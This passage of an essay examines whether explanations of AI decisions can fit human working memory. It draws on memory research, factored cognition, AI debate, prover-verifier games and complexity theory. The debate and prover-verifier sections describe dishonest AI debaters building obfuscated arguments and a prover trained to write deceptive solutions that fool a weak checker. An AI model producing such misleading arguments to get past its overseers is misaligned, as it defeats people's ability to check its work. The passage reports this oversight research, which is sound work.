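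Other tasks give figures of six or seven. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared one of these tasks with the squares task and found that the figures differed by only about one unit. They suggest that people doing the squares task spend one unit on the procedure itself. At the low end, in an experiment described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who were unable to silently rehearse the words they had to remember recalled about three chunks, whether these were single words or well-learned pairs.

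The bank's network takes in twenty facts about each applicant, so it matters less here whether the limit is three or seven than what people lose when they exceed it. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, tested people on lists of words. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but when they chose a wrong word, it was nearly always from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of which went where. So the limit may apply more to the connections between items than to the items. That would be a bigger problem for explanations, which consist largely of connections.

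### Thirty academics and some bar graphs

The psychologist Graeme Halford built a theory on the connections between variables. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) gives the example of choosing a restaurant. The choice depends on how much money you have. It may also depend on the importance of the occasion, which may count for more when you have plenty of money. Hunger may make you extravagant too, unless you are really poor. Each factor changes the effect of the others, so you can't consider them one at a time. Halford and colleagues put the limit at about four variables, counting the restaurant itself as one, and call it a soft limit because it varies somewhat between people.

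On this theory, the number of steps in a task doesn't matter. Counting a box of peas takes many steps, but they are all easy. "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" has only nine words, but most people struggle with it because they have to work out who saw, who met and who slept all at the same time. (The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept.)

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested the limit directly in *How many variables can humans process?* They showed bar graphs of made-up results to 30 academics who were used to interpreting statistical data. The participants had to fill in the gaps in a description next to each set of graphs so that it matched the bars.

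Suppose the bars show how much people like different cakes. They rate fresh carrot cake 8 and frozen carrot cake 4, but fresh chocolate cake 7 and frozen chocolate cake 6. Freshness adds 4 points to carrot cake and 1 to chocolate cake, a difference of 3. Statisticians call this a two-way interaction, because the effect of freshness depends on flavour. In a three-way interaction, the difference of 3 would change depending on whether the cakes had icing. In a four-way interaction, the size of that change would depend on whether the cakes were rich or low-fat, and a five-way interaction would add one more factor.

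Nobody can describe such a pattern one factor at a time, and because the data were invented, nobody had learned useful chunks for them. The researchers also kept the amount of text and the number of bars about the same in the main comparisons, for example by comparing two three-way problems with one four-way problem, so people were less likely to fail simply because they had more to read.

The participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Their confidence also fell. The press release *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) quotes remarks such as "I kept losing information". The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) reports Halford's warning that overloaded workers may simplify a task, overlook something and so make the wrong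 decision. People who find an explanation too complicated could easily do the same.

The experiment is good evidence of what people can do with an unfamiliar pattern in one sitting. It had only thirty participants, but they interpreted data for a living, so most other people would probably do worse. But Halford went much further and told the university that people couldn't understand the world if it had five dimensions. Mathematicians can work with five-dimensional shapes by calculation, as they do with the tesseract, and the participants had no time to develop that kind of method.

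### From 1,024 cases to ten numbers

The burden grows quickly because each new yes-or-no factor doubles the number of cases to keep apart, so *k* factors that all interact produce 2^*k* cases. Suppose a bank asks applicants four yes-or-no questions, and the importance of each answer depends on all the others. The clerk then needs a separate decision for each of 16 kinds of applicant. Ten questions give 1,024 kinds, and twenty give 1,048,576. If all twenty facts in the bank's network interacted, the number would be higher still, because many of them have more than two possible values.

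If the ten answers affected the decision independently, the bank could give each one a fixed number of points and approve everyone with more than 50. The clerk would then need only ten numbers and a cut-off. If the answers interacted only in five separate pairs, there would be four cases for each pair, or 20 altogether.

Grouping can also help when the factors interact. Suppose five of the ten questions are about income, and they matter only for deciding whether someone is a steady earner. The clerk needs 32 cases to decide that. The label "steady earner" and the other five questions make six factors, which need 64 more cases. The total is 96 instead of 1,024, and a clerk who has learned to recognize steady earners no longer has to work through the first 32.

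Halford and colleagues give a precise test of whether a pattern can be split up like this. For example, three facts might be that John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. These can be stored as two simpler lists, one of who plays which game (John tennis, John soccer, Mark soccer) and one of where each game is played (tennis at the school, soccer at the park). Joining the lists gives back exactly the original facts. But if Mark also played soccer at the school, the second list has to include soccer at the school, and joining the lists then gives a combination that wasn't among the facts, John playing soccer at the school. Splitting the facts by person or by place fails too, so someone has to keep person, game and place together to get the facts right.

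Whether a pattern passes this test depends on both the pattern and the person. A network might learn a pattern about borrowers that splits neatly into pairs, or one that doesn't split at all, and no one can tell which from the network's accuracy.

But a pattern that can't be split isn't always hard to understand. Suppose the bank approves everyone who answers yes to at least six of the ten questions. Whether any one answer matters depends on the other nine, and there are still 1,024 cases, but the clerk only has to count the yeses. So 2^*k* is the number of cases someone would have to learn if there were no shorter rule. The participants in Halford's experiment may not have had time to find one.

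### Chess masters and a runner

People can also learn to fit more into a single chunk. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master remembered far more pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Apparently the master remembered familiar groups of pieces instead of single ones, with a working memory no larger than the beginner's.

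Steve Faloon, a typical Carnegie Mellon undergraduate according to Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, could at first repeat about seven random digits read to him. He was a keen runner, so he learned to remember groups of digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. He then arranged these groups into larger ones. After 18 months he had reached 70 digits, and Chase and Ericsson, in *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span*, saw no sign that he was approaching a limit. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reports that he reached 79 after more than 230 hours of practice.

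When the experimenters switched from digits to consonants, he could again remember only about six. Practice had taught him to store digits in long-term memory and retrieve them quickly, but it hadn't enlarged his working memory. Chase and Ericsson mention other experts who seem to exceed the usual limits only in their own field, including telegraph operators who could fall 15 to 20 words behind an incoming Morse message and still write it down correctly.

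Someone who spends years studying one kind of network may therefore learn to see patterns in it that nobody else can, but may have to start again with another kind. Faloon's method also depended on running times he already knew, just as the chess masters' method depended on real games. If the parts of a machine's pattern never recur, nobody can learn to recognize them.

Remembering 79 digits is also different from understanding a relation among 79 things. Halford and colleagues point out that people can't see the relations inside a chunk while using it as one. A driver can treat speed as a single number on a dial, but to work out how speed changes when the distance goes up and the time goes down, the driver has to think about all three again. This isn't a serious problem if people can unpack the chunk when necessary. Students of physics first learn speed as distance divided by time, then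 acceleration as the change in speed divided by time, then force as mass times acceleration. They never need to relate more than four things at once, although the idea of force depends on many more.

### When a new word slows people down

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested whether adding chunks to an explanation helps people use it, along with the effects of two other kinds of complexity. They asked people on an online job site to work with rules about what imaginary aliens liked to eat or which medicines the aliens needed. They chose aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. One rule might be that an alien who is calm, or who is nodding while the sun shines, wants either spices or vegetables with grains. Participants had to predict what the model would recommend, check a recommendation, or say whether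 a recommendation would still be right if one fact changed.

The lists had two to ten rules. Some introduced up to five new concepts, and some repeated the same facts. New concepts had the largest effect, followed by the length of the list and then by repetition. This ranking was the same for food and medicine, and for all three tasks.

The researchers either defined a concept once and then used its name, or spelled it out every time. In the figures from *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), people were 12 to 15 seconds faster when the concepts had no names. The researchers had expected names to save time, according to their later paper, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). Each additional rule slowed people by about three or four seconds, and each additional concept by about five to eight. Accuracy changed much less,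 so complexity mostly made people slower rather than wrong.

This is a useful warning for anyone who, like Hewitt and colleagues, wants to teach people new words for machine concepts. But reading a definition at the top of a page doesn't yet make a word a chunk in Miller's sense. The letters FBI form a single chunk only for people who already know the abbreviation. Halford and colleagues describe chunking as a kind of learning that takes time, and these participants had very little time to get used to the new words. A fairer test of new vocabulary would bring the same people back every day for a month.

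Ten rules are still far fewer than a real model may need, and people can have trouble even with a model that involves no interactions. Over several experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, showed 3,800 participants a model that predicted home prices from either two or eight facts about each home. Some participants saw how the model combined the facts, and others saw only its prediction. Those who saw how the two-fact model worked were better at predicting its output.

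But they weren't any more likely to follow the model's advice when that would have helped them. And when the model made a large mistake, people who could see how it worked were less likely to notice and correct it than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think those who could see how it worked probably had too much information to deal with. If so, people who use their attention to follow a model's arithmetic may have too little left to ask whether the answer is sensible. The model added up the effects of the separate facts, so eight of them should have been much easier to deal with than a four-way interaction, but avoiding interactions evidently isn't enough to make a model easy to use.

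### Pencil and paper

People who share Greg Egan's confidence that a very large notebook can make up for limited working memory say that understanding something doesn't require holding it all in mind at once. People understand long novels they could never recite, and nobody thinks memorizing the text would help them understand it better. If a person can write down each part of an idea and come back to it later, the size of their working memory should affect only how long they take to understand it.

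Their opponents reply that paper can store the parts of an idea but can't relate them to one another. They imagine a 100,000-page book that nobody can summarize, in which no page makes sense without most of the others. A reader could look up any page but would always have forgotten something needed to understand it. They can't give a real example of such a book, though, and people who think a notebook can make up for limited working memory would say that a better editor could make the book understandable.

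In *Draft/WIP*, the blogger Raemon argues that nobody could invent an idea that required them to consider 30 parts at once, even with a whiteboard, unless they first found a way to see it as fewer parts. He guesses that writing things down might raise the limit to about ten, but admits that he made up this number. He also thinks researchers should put more work into improving explanations, so that others can learn to treat a cluster of ideas as one.

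Many experiments on working memory can't show whether it sets the limit, because they don't let people write anything down. In one test from *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* (Du and Sun, 2022), students had to put letters in order using clues such as B < G, G > K and B < K. The researchers banned notes and put the answers on a separate page so the task wouldn't be too easy. This suggests that notes help a great deal with such problems, but it doesn't show that notes help with all of them.

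Halford and colleagues describe a better experiment, in which children learned that a red block goes above a green one and a green one above a blue one. The children found it easier to build the tower than to say in advance whether red or blue would be higher. While building, they could place one pair at a time and look at the result, but to predict the order they had to combine both pairs in their heads. When both tasks required the same number of relations for each decision, the difference disappeared. So the blocks helped because they let the children do the work in smaller pieces.

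Paper can also turn a relation into something people can see. *Flexibility in data interpretation* points out that a reader can take in the bend of a line on a graph as one thing, without looking at each point on it. Halford's limit doesn't apply to vision, which handles far more information at once, so a good picture may help people exceed it. But the academics in his experiment had graphs in front of them and still failed. The graphs contained all the data but didn't make a five-way interaction visible.

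They could have solved those problems with a pencil. A five-way interaction among yes-or-no factors involves 32 bars. Someone could subtract them in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get eight, and continue until one number was left. A schoolchild could do the 31 subtractions, but someone would have to explain the method first. Halford and colleagues say that people have to grasp the structure of a problem before they can work out how to divide it into steps. A child who only followed the instructions might also get the answer without understanding the interaction, like the man in Searle's Chinese room, who answers questions in Chinese by following rules but doesn't understand the language.

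However, paper would let a child work slowly, and one who kept at it might notice that each bar is added or subtracted exactly once. In the cake example, (8 − 4) − (7 − 6) is the same as 8 − 4 − 7 + 6. The same is true of all 32 bars in a five-way interaction, so raising any bar by one point always changes the final answer by exactly one point, up or down. Someone who knows this can answer a what-if question about the interaction without redoing the other subtractions, though they probably still can't picture the interaction as a whole.

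## Do many simple steps add up to understanding the whole?

A child who does 31 easy subtractions can solve a problem that defeated 30 academics. Perhaps people can deal with any explanation too big for working memory the same way, by splitting it into pieces small enough for anyone. They could even share out the pieces, so that nobody had to deal with the whole.

### A hundred assistants with fifteen minutes each

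The factored cognition hypothesis holds that people can solve hard problems by repeatedly splitting them into small tasks, each of which someone can do without knowing the larger problem. It grew out of work by the AI researcher Paul Christiano and the research group Ought. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question about a field of physics you have never heard of, and you will probably fail. But suppose you can hand out 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that you get their answers at once. If each copy has 100 assistants too, the whole team puts in about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, with each member working for only 15 minutes.

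Here is a small example. Ines has to find out whether a heat pump would be cheaper to run than the gas boiler in a house that needs 12,000 kWh of heat a year. She passes on two questions:

- **Jonas** works out what 12,000 kWh of heat costs from a gas boiler. He looks up the price of gas (8 cents per kWh) and the share of it that a boiler turns into heat (90%), and answers €1,067.
- **Petra** works out what the same heat costs from a heat pump. She asks **Omar** to divide 12,000 by 3, because a heat pump gives about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. Omar answers 4,000. Petra looks up the price of electricity (30 cents per kWh) and answers €1,200.

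Ines reports that gas is €133 a year cheaper. She is right, and every step is easy to check. But she can't say whether the answer would change if electricity cost 24 cents, because she has never seen the price or the amount of electricity. (It would, since the heat pump would then cost €960.) Omar doesn't know that the question was about heating.

### Programming in relay

In late 2018 Ought helped to test whether real people could work like this. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes how 103 volunteer programmers worked for ten minutes each on mathematical puzzles that would have taken a player working alone 20 to 90 minutes. One puzzle was to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. When a player's time was up, someone who had never seen the problem took over the notes and code.

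The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. One puzzle passed through 41 people, who worked on it for nearly seven hours in total and still failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that none of them found in their ten minutes each. One player remembered opening ten pages of notes, and said that in a few cases it took the full ten minutes to read the problem and what others had tried. This player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

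The result of four out of 40 is less bad than it sounds, because the players spent only 48 hours altogether, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and many chains ended before one person working alone would have finished. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay. Goldhaber later added that the puzzles, the teams or the software might have caused the poor result. The mistake that lasted so long is still a problem for the hypothesis, because finding it required someone to know both what the code was for and what each line did.

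### Judging a film review one step at a time

Checking an argument should be easier to divide among people than inventing one. Ought (2020) tried dividing up the checking, using film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with quotations and, in larger arguments, with subclaims that had their own quotations. Another expert added quotations against the claim. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

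Judges who saw a claim without any evidence did no better than chance. With the larger trees, which had about four steps on average, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. It was therefore right 69% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. But the researchers chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the results. With two other settings they report, accuracy fell to 59% and 55%, and they called the method brittle.

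Some of the mistakes are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, whom Ebert called "kids" and "brats" in the quotations. He meant immature adults, which was clear from the review but not from any short quotation. In another review, a paragraph listed the indignities in the life of a woman called Ruth. No single sentence showed much about whether the film was good, but the paragraph as a whole was favourable.

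Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases. They may, but they also give judges more chances to make mistakes. If judges accept each valid step 90% of the time, a true claim with four steps is accepted about 66% of the time, and one with 30 steps about 4%.

Language models can also do the small tasks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had models answer sub-questions in separate contexts. This made the models' stated reasoning more faithful, but it improved accuracy less than ordinary step-by-step reasoning does.

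### Debate

A person doesn't have to check every step if someone can point to the one that matters. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AIs should argue in front of a human judge, each trying to expose the other's mistakes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one AI has written a large change to a program. The second AI claims that one function gives the wrong result. The first traces through the function to defend it, and the second disputes a step that relies on a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge now only has to look up which version the program uses, and can ignore the rest of the program.

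Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. The debaters can divide it into ten groups of 100, then one of these into ten groups of ten, and then one of those into single steps. If the critic knows where the mistake is, the judge reaches it after three choices and checks one step instead of 1,000.

### One false step in a thousand

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) had people debate physics problems in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often construct what they call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal mistake that is very hard to find. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither could say which step failed.

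If one of 1,000 steps is false, the honest debater can say only that each has a 0.1% chance of being the false one. If the judge checks 20 at random, there is a 98% chance that all of them are true. To have a 95% chance of finding the mistake, the judge must check 950, which is almost as much work as checking them all. A dishonest debater can make the same complaint about an argument whose 1,000 steps are all true. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument whose steps look fine and a debater who insists that it contains a mistake.

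Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a number hundreds of digits long. Suppose both debaters know from a quick test that it isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that there are no prime factors below X and none above it, so there are none at all. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't reliably tell which, because anyone who could would be able to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this trick. They were more worried about their physics debates, where honest arguments were also long and could fail because of one mistake.

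Some long arguments are safer because a few false steps don't make the conclusion wrong. If a 1,000-step argument reaches a wrong conclusion only when at least 100 steps are false, then checking 20 random steps of an argument with a wrong conclusion will find a false step about 88% of the time.

The problem is especially serious for reasoning based on learned patterns. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowing something by reasoning step by step from knowing it by generalizing from data, and debate is designed for the first kind. An experienced physicist may be rightly confident of an answer because it resembles hundreds of others. To convince a layperson, the physicist has to construct a much longer argument that doesn't rely on those resemblances, and the instincts that produced the answer may not help to find a mistake in the argument. Even if every step is true, the longer argument doesn't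 accurately describe how the physicist reached the answer.

### Making the arguer find the error

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied in 2025 with a different kind of debate. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The two AIs repeat these steps on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge.

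In the argument with 1,000 steps, the estimator can give each group of 100 a 10% chance of containing the mistake, each group of ten a 1% chance and each single step a 0.1% chance. A prover who doesn't know where the mistake is will almost certainly pick a true step, for which the estimator's figure is off by only 0.1 percentage points. Because the reward depends on the size of this error, the prover earns almost nothing. A dishonest prover therefore gains little by hiding a mistake so well that it can't find the mistake itself.

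Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a dishonest prover can't win on average against an estimator with somewhat more computing power. To prove that an honest prover wins, they need two assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every sub-question in its own argument, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. Formally, if each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, where *ρ* is fairly small.

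For example, suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. At least 100 of these 400 would have to be wrong before the studies no longer favoured the drug. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, we expect four wrong studies, so the chance of 100 is at most 4%, and *ρ* is 4. But if a conclusion depends on all of 1,000 steps, and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 100%, so *ρ* is 1,000. The method rejects unstable arguments, including true ones. This caution is reasonable for evidence about a drug, but most mathematical proofs depend on every step, so they need a checker that makes no mistakes, such as a computer checking a formal proof.

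The result is purely theoretical. The main theorem in an early version had an error in the definition of stability. Three other researchers found and fixed the error, then became co-authors.

### Solutions a weaker checker can follow

Another approach is to train a machine to write arguments that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a language model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimized ones.

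The researchers then added a much weaker model as a checker. They rewarded the stronger model for solutions that the checker accepted, sometimes correct ones and sometimes wrong ones, and trained the checker on both. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A deceptive solution gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The multiplication is right, but Shawna should be 9 and her father 45.

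After several rounds, people with 45 seconds per solution could judge the model's honest solutions as well as they could before this training. But the model's accuracy rose only half as much as it did when training rewarded correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracy at 60% instead of 80%.

Kim and Lee avoid this loss of accuracy by using two models. One learns only to get the right answer, and the other rewrites its solutions for a weak checker. In their experiment, the first model was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained to do both. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to follow. They call a rewritten solution faithful if it gives the same answer as the original, even if it doesn't describe how the first model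 reached that answer.

Kirchner and colleagues make a similar distinction. They wanted people to be able to tell whether a solution is correct, whatever reasoning the model used to find it. They also doubt that their method would work where people can't justify a conclusion in words, as with recognizing a face.

### Who understands the answer?

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman hopes that debate can reach a point where "the human fully understood why that answer is correct". But debate is better at explaining why something is wrong than why it is right. A judge who discovers that a program relies on the wrong version of a library knows why it fails. If the program is fine, the judge has checked one step and learned only that one objection was mistaken. The judge may then have good reason to trust the program without being able to say how it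 works.

The same is true of the people who judged the film reviews. As a group, they could have good reason to accept a claim about a review that none of them had read.

Someone who wants to understand the answer can go through the tree afterwards. Ines could read the others' notes in a minute and would then know what happens if the price of electricity falls. This works because she can think about the cost of gas and the amount of electricity without repeating the calculations behind them. A tree with thousands of steps could help in the same way if its intermediate results were equally meaningful.

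But people can split a calculation into easy steps without producing any meaningful intermediate results. The bank could hire 5,440 clerks and give each of them one multiplication from Anna's loan decision, but she would learn no more from their worksheets than if one clerk had done all the multiplications. She would need someone to find a few meaningful intermediate results, and the network may not have any.

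## Can every explanation be made simpler?

A simple counting argument proves that some explanations have no simpler version, if the simpler version must be shorter and still exact. Many people believe that every explanation can be made simpler, and Feynman's remark about first-year lectures encourages them. An optimist of this kind would tell Anna not to give up, because someone who looked harder might still find a simple account of the network's decision.

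### Fewer than one in a thousand

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it exactly. A row of a million zeros has a very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. So do the first million digits of π, which look random but follow from a short formula. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record. Programs are longer in some languages than in others, but as Rao (2025) explains in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, this hardly matters for large objects, because changing languages adds at most the fixed length of a program that translates one language into the other.

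There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, or rows of *n* zeros and ones. Their descriptions are also strings of bits, and the number of descriptions more than 10 bits shorter than *n* is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*n*−11), or 2^(*n*−10) − 1. Each description can stand for only one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than 10 bits. For example, there are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits but only 1,023 descriptions of nine bits or fewer. Yampolskiy relied on a result of this kind when he argued that advanced AI is unexplainable.

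The same counting applies to loans. A bank that asks ten yes-or-no questions can write any policy as 1,024 bits, one for each possible set of answers, with a 1 meaning approval. More than 99.9% of the possible policies have no exact description shorter than 1,014 bits, so almost none can be shortened much without changing some of the decisions. "Approve everyone with at least six yeses" is one of the rare exceptions.

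A short description isn't always easy to understand, though. Ken Thompson's table of chess moves has a low Kolmogorov complexity, because a fairly short program containing the rules of chess can generate it, but it still baffled two international masters. Teachers often make an explanation easier by making it longer, with examples and pictures. They can do this even when nobody can shorten the explanation, but the additions won't help much if the shortest version already fills a library.

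There is also no general method for calculating Kolmogorov complexity, so someone who has searched for years for a short description without finding one may have missed it. The counting argument therefore only partly supports Deutsch's critics, because it proves that some patterns have no short exact description but not that any machine has learned one of them.

### Why learned patterns are not random

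Deutsch's supporters can reply that nobody would want to learn a random pattern and no machine could. Suppose the bank had tossed a coin to decide on each of its 1,024 kinds of applicant. A network trained on 900 of them would learn nothing about the other 124 and would get about half of them wrong. A network that does well on cases outside its training data must have found some regularity, and regularities make shorter descriptions possible.

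The description may still be far too long for a person. If all twenty facts used by the network that refused Anna were yes-or-no, a complete list of its decisions would have 1,048,576 entries of one bit each. The network's 5,440 weights, at 32 bits each, take up 174,080 bits. These weights are already a description of its decisions, about a sixth as long as the list, but the clerk can't use them.

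### Three conditions or forty

People seldom need an exact description. Suppose the bank finds two rules that imitate its network. One has three conditions and agrees with the network in 90% of cases, while the other has 40 conditions and agrees in 99%. With 10,000 applicants, the short rule differs from the network on 1,000 decisions and the long one on 100, so each of the 37 extra conditions corrects about 24 decisions on average. A clerk can remember three conditions while talking to a customer, but would have to look up the 40.

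Which rule is better depends on which applicants the 1,000 lost cases involve. They might be applicants with scores very close to the cut-off. The network would have reversed many of those decisions if the applicant had earned a few euros more or less, so an explanation that gets them wrong loses little. But if 800 of the 1,000 were among the bank's 1,000 self-employed applicants, the short rule would be right for only 20% of the self-employed, compared with about 98% of everyone else.

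Mistakes that cluster like this do more harm, but they are easier to fix. If the bank adds a fourth condition that reverses the rule's answer for self-employed people, the number of mistakes falls from 1,000 to 400. Mistakes scattered among all kinds of applicants might take dozens of conditions to remove.

The cases a simplification gets wrong can also be the ones that matter. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) describes a controller that reads two hazard sensors and then brakes, steers or continues. Of the four equally likely combinations of readings, one calls for braking, one for steering and two for continuing. A simplified controller that ignores the second sensor is right 75% of the time, but it brakes every time it should steer.

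Sometimes testing doesn't reveal the lost cases. Simas also examined a program that recognizes digits from sixteen blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every decision on 510 test inputs, but fifteen were needed for all 4.3 billion possible inputs. An explanation that mentions only eleven blocks would therefore match the program on every test input but be wrong on some others. Most possible inputs presumably look nothing like digits, so these errors may never matter to an honest user, but they would matter a great deal if someone were trying to fool the program.

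### Rao's limits on explanation

Rao formalizes this trade-off by defining an explanation as a simple function that imitates the model. For every limit on the explanation's length, there is a smallest error it can achieve. The central theorem is that any explanation significantly shorter than the model's shortest program must disagree with the model on at least one input. If the explanation agreed with the model on every input, it would itself be a program for the model, which is impossible because it is shorter than the shortest one.

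This makes the floor precise, but a single disagreement in a billion cases would satisfy the theorem, so the bank can't use it to determine whether a good approximation exists.

Rao has a stronger result for random yes-or-no rules: any explanation much shorter than the full list of answers will almost certainly be wrong for at least a quarter of all inputs. The paper extends this to explanations nearly as long as the list, which can't be right. An explanation could copy the first 60% of the answers and give "no" for the rest. About half of the remaining 40% would be wrong, which is only 20% of the total. The proof works for explanations up to about 18% as long as the list, but it only covers random rules, which a network couldn't have learned from examples.

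The number of inputs is a more realistic worry. If a model is smooth, meaning that a small change in the inputs never makes the output jump, we can describe it by dividing the range of each input into steps and listing one output for every combination. With ten steps per input, two inputs need 100 entries and twenty need 10^20. Many models have far shorter descriptions, such as those whose inputs simply add up. Rao also points out that real data tend to fill only a small part of the possible space. If a model's 1,000 inputs vary together in only about ten independent ways, the length of the list depends on the ten rather than the 1,000.

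A model's behaviour is easier to explain near one case than everywhere. Suppose changing Anna's repayments by up to €20 a month never moves her score by more than 0.01. Then "the score is about 0.46" is a short and accurate explanation of what the network does with everyone in that range who is otherwise like her. But it is no use to her, because it doesn't mention anything she could change.

Rao concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. But the argument measures error by the worst case. If a model outputs only yes or no, an explanation that is wrong about one applicant in a billion counts as badly as one that is always wrong. Judged by average error, a very complex model might still have a simple explanation that is nearly always right. Rao's advice to regulators is more convincing than the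 theorem. A law that demands "full explainability" without allowing for any error requires an explanation at least as long as the model's shortest program, so lawmakers should state how much error they will accept and for what purpose.

### Computations with no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram thinks some things are hard to explain even when their description is very short. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he argues that with many processes the only way to find out what happens is to go through every step. He calls this computational irreducibility.

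Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata, in which each row of black and white cells determines the next. In one, rule 30, a cell's new colour depends on its old colour and those of its two neighbours. If the left neighbour was white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour was black. If the left neighbour was black, the cell becomes black only when both of the others were white. Starting from one black cell, this produces a pattern that looks largely random. The pattern's Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, because the rule and the number of rows describe it completely. But if he is right about such systems, finding the colour of a cell in the millionth row takes about as much computation as running the automaton that far.

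Wolfram bases this on a broad conjecture of his own, that nearly all processes that aren't obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. If so, no brain or AI could systematically work out their results faster than the processes do. But Wolfram also says that every irreducible system contains endless "pockets" of reducibility, meaning aspects that people can predict with little effort. Scientists work mostly in these pockets.

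One of his experiments suggests that neural networks do too. He trained a network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, giving it the top half of a pattern and asking for the bottom half. It usually got the simple regions right and the complicated ones only roughly right. If networks succeed mainly where there is a shortcut, then the patterns they find in the world should have shorter explanations, though perhaps not short enough for a person to understand.

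Wolfram is more pessimistic about the computation inside the network. For *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* he built trainable systems small enough to see in full. One was a grid in which each cell followed one of two simple rules. The goal was a pattern that started from a single black cell and died out after exactly 50 steps. A program changed the rule at one random cell, kept the change unless it made the result worse, and repeated this until the pattern lasted exactly 50 steps.

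Different runs found different solutions, and most of them contained no mechanism that Wolfram could identify and just seemed to "happen to work". Yet he could easily build a simple solution by hand if he put one of the two rules in a single well-chosen place. The random changes normally missed this solution. He concludes that machine learning picks out complicated computations that happen to work, rather than constructing mechanisms, and that people shouldn't expect a "general narrative explanation" of those computations.

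These experiments are good evidence that a system can do a simple task in a needlessly complicated way, and that seeing every part of it may not help people understand it. Wolfram couldn't see an explanation for the complicated solutions in the pictures, but that doesn't prove there isn't one. The task also didn't require a general method, since there was only one starting pattern. When he trained another grid to compute a simple function, the training examples covered every input it was meant to handle. A network that has to handle new cases needs a solution that works beyond its training examples.

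Real networks may well contain both a mechanism that people can describe and a remainder much like Wolfram's grids. Gross and colleagues found a clear mechanism in the small transformers they studied, but also errors in which they could find no pattern.

### The cost of finding a short explanation

A short explanation may exist but be very hard to find. Suppose Anna's income, repayments and rent record guarantee that the network will refuse her, whatever the other seventeen facts are. Computer scientists call such a set of facts a sufficient reason. Telling her a sufficient reason is useful, especially if it is the shortest one.

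If all twenty facts are yes-or-no, checking that these three are sufficient could mean trying all 131,072 combinations of the other seventeen. To find the shortest sufficient reason, a program could try every set of facts with every combination of the rest, for a total of 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, trials. At a million trials a second, this would take about an hour. With 100 facts, it would take far longer than the age of the universe.

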